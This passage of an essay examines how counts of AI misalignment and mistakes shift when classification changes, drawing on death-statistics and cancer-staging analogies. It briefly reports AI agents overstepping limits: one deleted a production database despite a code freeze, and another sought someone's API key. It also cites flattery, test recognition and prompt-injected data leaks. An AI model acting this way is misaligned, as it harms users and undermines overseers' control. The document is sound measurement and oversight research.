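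A scan can change a patient's diagnosis without changing the disease, but a model that learns an action is harmful may stop taking it. Some harms therefore disappear instead of changing category. Comparability ratios for causes of death don't have to allow for this, because they compare how the same deaths are classified.

Better ways of examining models can also raise the misalignment count. A better probe or more revealing written reasoning can show that a model knew something, when an earlier examiner would have called the same harm a mistake. A rise in misalignment may therefore include some cases where the models knew more and others where examiners could detect more of what the models knew. Recoding old incidents corrects for the change in examiners, but separating the models' knowledge from their disposition requires other methods.

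### How moving one harm changes two averages

Suppose a register scores severity from 1 to 10. It contains four mistakes, scored 1, 2, 3 and 6, and two cases of misalignment, scored 8 and 10. The average severity is 3 for mistakes and 9 for misalignment. The next model causes the same six harms, but it knows about the one scored 6.

| | Mistakes | Average | Misalignment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
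| Older model | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 3 | 8, 10 | 9 |
| Newer model | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 6, 8, 10 | 8 |

When a harm is reclassified from mistake to misalignment, the average severity of both categories falls if that harm was worse than the average mistake but milder than the average case of misalignment. A developer could then truthfully announce that both mistakes and misalignment had become less severe on average, even though no harm had changed.

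If mistakes are the more severe category, the effect reverses. For example, mistakes with severity scores of 6, 8 and 10 average 8, and misalignment incidents with scores of 1, 2 and 3 average 2. Reclassifying the 6 as misalignment raises the averages to 9 and 3, so both categories seem to be getting worse. This may be the more realistic case, since the researchers who collected transcripts from X found that the more severe harms in them were hard to attribute to scheming.

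The overall average is 5 for both models in the table, but it can mislead when the newer model avoids some of the harms. If the newer model learned to avoid the three mildest harms and still caused the other three, the average would rise from 5 to 8 even though the sum of the scores fell from 30 to 24. Comparing the number of harms at each severity level is safer than comparing any of these averages.

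### Splitting a trend into awareness and disposition

One country may have a higher death rate than another because its people are older, or because people of the same age die more often. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa showed how to divide such a difference between the two causes, in a paper that Das Gupta (1993), in *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, calls a classic. The same arithmetic can divide a change in knowing harms between the awareness share, k, and the knowing-harm rate, a. With N opportunities for each model, and the numbers 1 and 2 for the older and newer model:

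Effect of awareness = N × (k₂ − k₁) × (a₁ + a₂)/2

Effect of disposition = N × (a₂ − a₁) × (k₁ + k₂)/2

Suppose the share of opportunities in which the model knows an action would be harmful (k) rises from 0.2 to 0.9, while the rate at which it acts anyway (a) halves from 0.02 to 0.01. Per 10,000 opportunities, knowing harms rise from 40 to 90. If each change is multiplied by the average of the other factor, greater awareness adds 10,000 × 0.7 × 0.015 = 105 knowing harms, and the lower rate of acting removes 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.55 = 55. The total rises by 50 even though the newer model is half as willing to do harm when it knows.

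The formulas use averages because the effect attributed to each change would otherwise depend on which came first. If k rises while a is still 2%, the rise adds 140 harms, and halving a then removes 90. If a halves first, that removes 20 harms, and the rise in k then adds 70. Kitagawa's method averages the two figures for each change.

Das Gupta's manual extends the method to more factors, so it can also account for growth in use. If the newer model also had three times as many opportunities, knowing harms would rise from 40 for the older model to 270 for the newer one. When the effects are averaged over every order in which the three changes could happen, wider use adds about 153 harms, greater awareness adds about 198, and the better disposition removes about 122.

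These figures divide up a difference between model generations and don't explain why any single harm happened. A summary of the U.S. Census Bureau manual *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* points out that race might strongly predict poverty and still explain little of the change in poverty between two years, if the racial mix hardly changed. Permission to delete files could likewise strongly predict harm in both model generations and account for none of the rise, if the same share of agents had it in both.

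The accuracy of the split also depends on the estimate of k. Suppose an examiner has counted the 40 and 90 knowing harms correctly and knows that k is 0.9 for the newer model, but isn't sure what it is for the older one.

| Older model's k | Its implied knowing-harm rate | Effect of awareness | Effect of disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | +200 | −150 |
| 0.2 | 2% | +105 | −55 |
| 0.4 | 1% | +50 | 0 |

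The same incident counts are compatible with a great improvement in disposition and with none at all.

The formulas also go wrong when the mix of cases changes. In the earlier example, the average knowing-harm rate fell from 2% to about 0.8% only because the model came to understand new kinds of cases. An analyst using the formulas would wrongly attribute a reduction of 64 harms to a better disposition. Applying the formulas to each type of harm separately avoids this error, but the older model has no knowing-harm rate to compare for the newly understood type, because it never understood those cases.

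### Total harm and opportunities

Anyone who publishes counts of misalignment and mistakes should publish total harm beside them, because moving a harm between categories can't change the total. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?*, a paper on lung cancer surgery, makes the same point about stage migration, which distorts survival within each stage but not survival in the whole cohort.

If total AI harm per opportunity rises along with misalignment, relabelling can't be the whole explanation. The same reasoning applies to cancer staging. *Will Rogers revisited* followed 3,592 patients with colorectal cancer and found that those whose pathologists had examined more lymph nodes lived longer. Stage migration could produce that pattern within each stage, but the pattern also held across all the patients together, so stage migration couldn't be the whole explanation.

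The total also has weaknesses. In the lung cancer study, six-month survival rose for the whole group as well, partly because the later patients entered the count at a more favourable point in their illness. A new monitor that finds harms nobody used to notice would distort an AI total in a similar way. To publish a total, projects such as METR's list would also have to do the extra work of collecting the mistakes they now leave out.

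An incident total needs a denominator, and opportunities for harm are harder to count than users. Whoever counts them has to define an opportunity in advance, for example as any session in which an agent is able to delete files it didn't create. Otherwise a developer could lower the rate from 2% to 0.5% by widening the definition so that 200 harms are divided by 40,000 sessions instead of 10,000. Some opportunities can't be defined in advance because the agent creates them, as when OpenAI's model was asked about county earnings and went looking for somebody else's API key. Counting opportunities also means keeping logs of many sessions in which nothing went wrong, which adds storage costs and reduces privacy.

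### How often a model that knows goes ahead

The figure closest to a model's disposition is the knowing-harm rate among cases where there is good evidence that the model knew:

Measured knowing-harm rate = harms with evidence of knowledge / all opportunities with evidence of knowledge

The denominator includes the times when the model recognised that an action was harmful and did not take it. Incident records don't contain these cases, so someone has to find them by reading a sample of ordinary sessions.

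The measured rate of knowing harm will be too high if investigators examine harmful sessions more closely than harmless ones. Suppose a model knowingly faces 10,000 opportunities to do harm and does harm in 200 of them, a rate of 2%. Investigators study the 200 harmful sessions closely and find evidence of knowledge in 60% of them, or 120. They skim the other 9,800 and find it in 20%, or 1,960. The measured rate is then 120 out of 2,080, or 5.8%, almost three times the true rate. One remedy is to cut every transcript off just before the action, so that graders decide what the model knew without seeing what it did next.

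The samples also have to be large. An examiner needs about 2,300 established cases for each model to distinguish a rate of 2% from one of 1%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If only a quarter of opportunities contain clear evidence of knowledge, the examiner has to read more than 9,000 transcripts per model.

The hardest quantity to measure in deployment is k. A model that notices a danger and avoids it may not mention it, and its behaviour then looks the same as if it had noticed nothing. Examiners could copy a session just before the action and ask the copy whether the action would be harmful and whether the developer would object. But the questions may alert the model to something it had overlooked, and a cautious model may answer yes to everything.

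Suppose that in 1,000 sampled opportunities a model mentions the harm unprompted in 250 and identifies it when asked in 800. Then k is probably between 0.25 and 0.8. For the older model in the previous example, that range would leave the effect of disposition almost entirely uncertain. A controlled test gives a narrower range for k, but it involves different work, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Anyone who reports a split should give the result at both ends of the plausible range for k.

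Outsiders can do little of this without the developers' help. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that public incident databases usually lack an agent's chain of thought, because reporting is voluntary and the material can be sensitive. They want developers and deployers to keep certain information and give it to investigators on request. They think an investigator may need activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools the agent used, among other things.

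### Running old and new models on the same items

Anderson and colleagues could isolate the effect of ICD-10 because they classified the same deaths twice. The nearest equivalent for AI is to give the older and newer model the same situations and compare what each does. Here is an invented result for 1,000 items:

| Older model | Newer model: no harm | Newer model: unknowing harm | Newer model: knowing harm | Total |
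|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 900 | 2 | 8 | 910 |
| Unknowing harm | 56 | 10 | 14 | 80 |
| Knowing harm | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 962 | 12 | 26 | 1,000 |

Knowing harms rise from 10 to 26. Of the 26, 14 used to be mistakes, four were already knowing, and eight are new, perhaps because the older model wasn't capable of them. Of the 80 original mistakes, 56 disappeared and 10 remained mistakes. The totals alone would show that knowing harms rose by 16, but not that six earlier ones disappeared or that mistakes becoming knowing harms were the largest source of the increase.

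Totals can hide such movements completely. Anderson and colleagues warn that a comparability ratio of exactly 1 doesn't mean that the same deaths are assigned to a cause before and after a revision, since equal numbers may have moved in and out.

Some of the changes in a table like this will be chance, because models don't behave identically every time. If a model takes a harmful action on three attempts out of ten, a single run will usually miss it, and the harm may seem to have disappeared. Testers therefore have to run each item many times with both models, which multiplies the cost. They also need continued access to the old model, which its developer may have retired, and items that neither model has seen in training. A newer model that recognises the test more often will have an unfair advantage.

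A conversion factor from a single comparison can quickly become outdated, as death statistics show. Nearly all the extra Alzheimer's deaths under ICD-10 came from the category of presenile dementia, which grew from 11,877 deaths in 1996 to 15,672 in 1998. A ratio based on 1998 deaths would have been at least 1.69 instead of 1.55, and Anderson and colleagues thought the 1999 ratio could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9. The CDC, the US public health agency, also says that a ratio for the whole population may not suit particular ages, races or sexes. Likewise, a factor measured on coding tasks would be unreliable for customer service, and each new pair of models would need its own comparison.

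### Recoding old incidents

Examiners' standards change over time, as models do. Pathologists use a number called the Gleason score to rate how aggressive a prostate cancer looks under the microscope. Peter Albertsen and colleagues at the UConn Health Center collected tissue slides from 1,858 men diagnosed between 1990 and 1992. A pathologist who didn't know the original scores graded the slides again by contemporary standards, and about 55% received a higher score. In Urology Times' *Decade-long Gleason shift may influence study conclusions*, Albertsen advised anyone comparing new patients with old ones to have the old slides read again "because the yardstick has changed".

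One panel should classify old and new AI incidents together, in random order. The panel shouldn't be told which model was involved, because graders may assume that a stronger model must have known better. Even then, a transcript's style or the tools it mentions can reveal which one it was. The panel should classify each incident under both the narrow and the expansive reading, as the FBI did with its two definitions.

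Recoding old incidents lets a panel judge them by the same standard as new ones, but the evidence is still unequal. Many old reports consist of a news story and a few screenshots, and a panel cannot recover a model's reasoning if nobody saved it.

Recoding old records under a new classification is also slow. American specialists spent more than seven years on the move to ICD-10. Their software couldn't handle about a fifth of the 1996 death certificates, which left more than 450,000 to code by hand. Coders had finished only 13,703 of these when Anderson and colleagues published. Errors in the software's decision tables also put some viral hepatitis deaths in the wrong category.

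Language models can recode incidents faster than people, but a panel of models also needs checking. In MIT's pilot study, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same classification on repeated runs 94% of the time on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69%. Reclassifying a register with the less consistent model would produce many changes that reflect only the model's inconsistency. MIT plans to hold back a set of incidents reviewed by people, to check that the tracker still performs well after each update. Such a set would also reveal drift in the standard a panel applies for what counts as knowing.

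### Keeping an "unknown" category

Coders should be able to record that the evidence doesn't show what a model knew. If they have to choose between mistake and misalignment anyway, the misalignment count will depend on which one they favor in doubtful cases.

Suppose 100 incidents with an older model include 30 knowing harms, 40 mistakes and 30 unknown cases. The misaligned share is between 30% and 60%. For 100 incidents with a newer model that has better logs, the figures are 45, 45 and 10, so the share is between 45% and 55%. The count of knowing harms has risen by half, but the true misaligned share could have risen or fallen.

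Such ranges are awkward to publish, and developers can easily put embarrassing cases in an unknown category. A developer who keeps few logs would have many unknowns and little proven misalignment. Publishing the unknowns alongside the other categories at least lets readers see this.

The standard of evidence also has to stay the same from one year to the next. Under ICD-9, a diagnosis of "Alzheimer's-type dementia" on a death certificate was not definitive enough for the death to count as Alzheimer's disease. Under ICD-10, any mention of Alzheimer's is enough, and this change produced most of the 55% jump. A register that first required explicit reasoning as proof of knowledge, and later accepted suspicious behaviour, could show a similar jump in misalignment.

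### Classifying by behaviour, outcome or cause

Because it is so hard to establish what a model knew, an incident register could leave that out. The deletion of Jason Lemkin's production database by an AI agent is an example of what a register would record instead.

The incident is a destructive action without permission when classified by behaviour. Assigning that label requires only the command and the instructions, so the label is the same whether the agent remembered the code freeze or had forgotten it. This makes behaviour the best basis for comparing generations, much as symptoms were for comparing the lung cancer patients. But the developer can't learn from the label whether to give the agent a better memory or train it to respect limits it already remembers.

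If we classify the incident by outcome, it is a loss of data that a rollback later repaired. Users and insurers care most about outcomes, which can be compared across very different systems. But outcomes also depend on luck and on other people's safeguards. The same deletion would be recorded as far more serious without a working rollback, and an attack that a good firewall stopped might not be recorded at all. A developer who looked only at outcomes could therefore conclude that a model behaves better when only the backups have improved.

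Ezell and colleagues propose classifying incidents by cause. They distinguish system factors, such as training data and design; contextual factors, such as unclear instructions or excessive access to tools; and cognitive errors in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Lemkin's case probably involves at least two of these, because the agent had access to the live database and ignored or misread the freeze.

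Of the three, cause is the most useful for choosing remedies, and it may be more useful than knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, an agent sends a user's private information to a stranger because a web page contained hidden instructions. Knowing that cause, the developer can filter what the agent reads, and whoever runs it can block such pages. Classifying the incident by knowledge would only show whether the agent realised what it was doing.

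Incidents are harder to count by cause. An incident can have several causes, so the categories overlap, and Ezell and colleagues accept that a badly specified reward could belong under either the system or its context. If a register records only one main cause per incident, its totals depend on the rule for choosing that cause. Recorded pneumonia deaths fell by 30% under ICD-10, largely because of such a rule. Even the developer may not know the cause. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined badly.

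A register could classify incidents by behaviour in its main series, so that generations remain comparable, and also record the cause, the outcome and what the model knew as separate fields wherever the evidence allows. Developers could then examine one kind of behaviour, such as unauthorised deletion, and see whether to address the remaining cases with better information or different training.

Keeping knowledge as a field is worthwhile even though it makes trends harder to read. *Relative prognostic value of TNM7 vs TNM6 in staging oesophageal cancer* compared two editions of the cancer staging rules on the same patients. The new edition moved 11.9% of them to another stage and artificially changed the survival rates for early-stage disease, but it also predicted patients' outcomes better than the old one.
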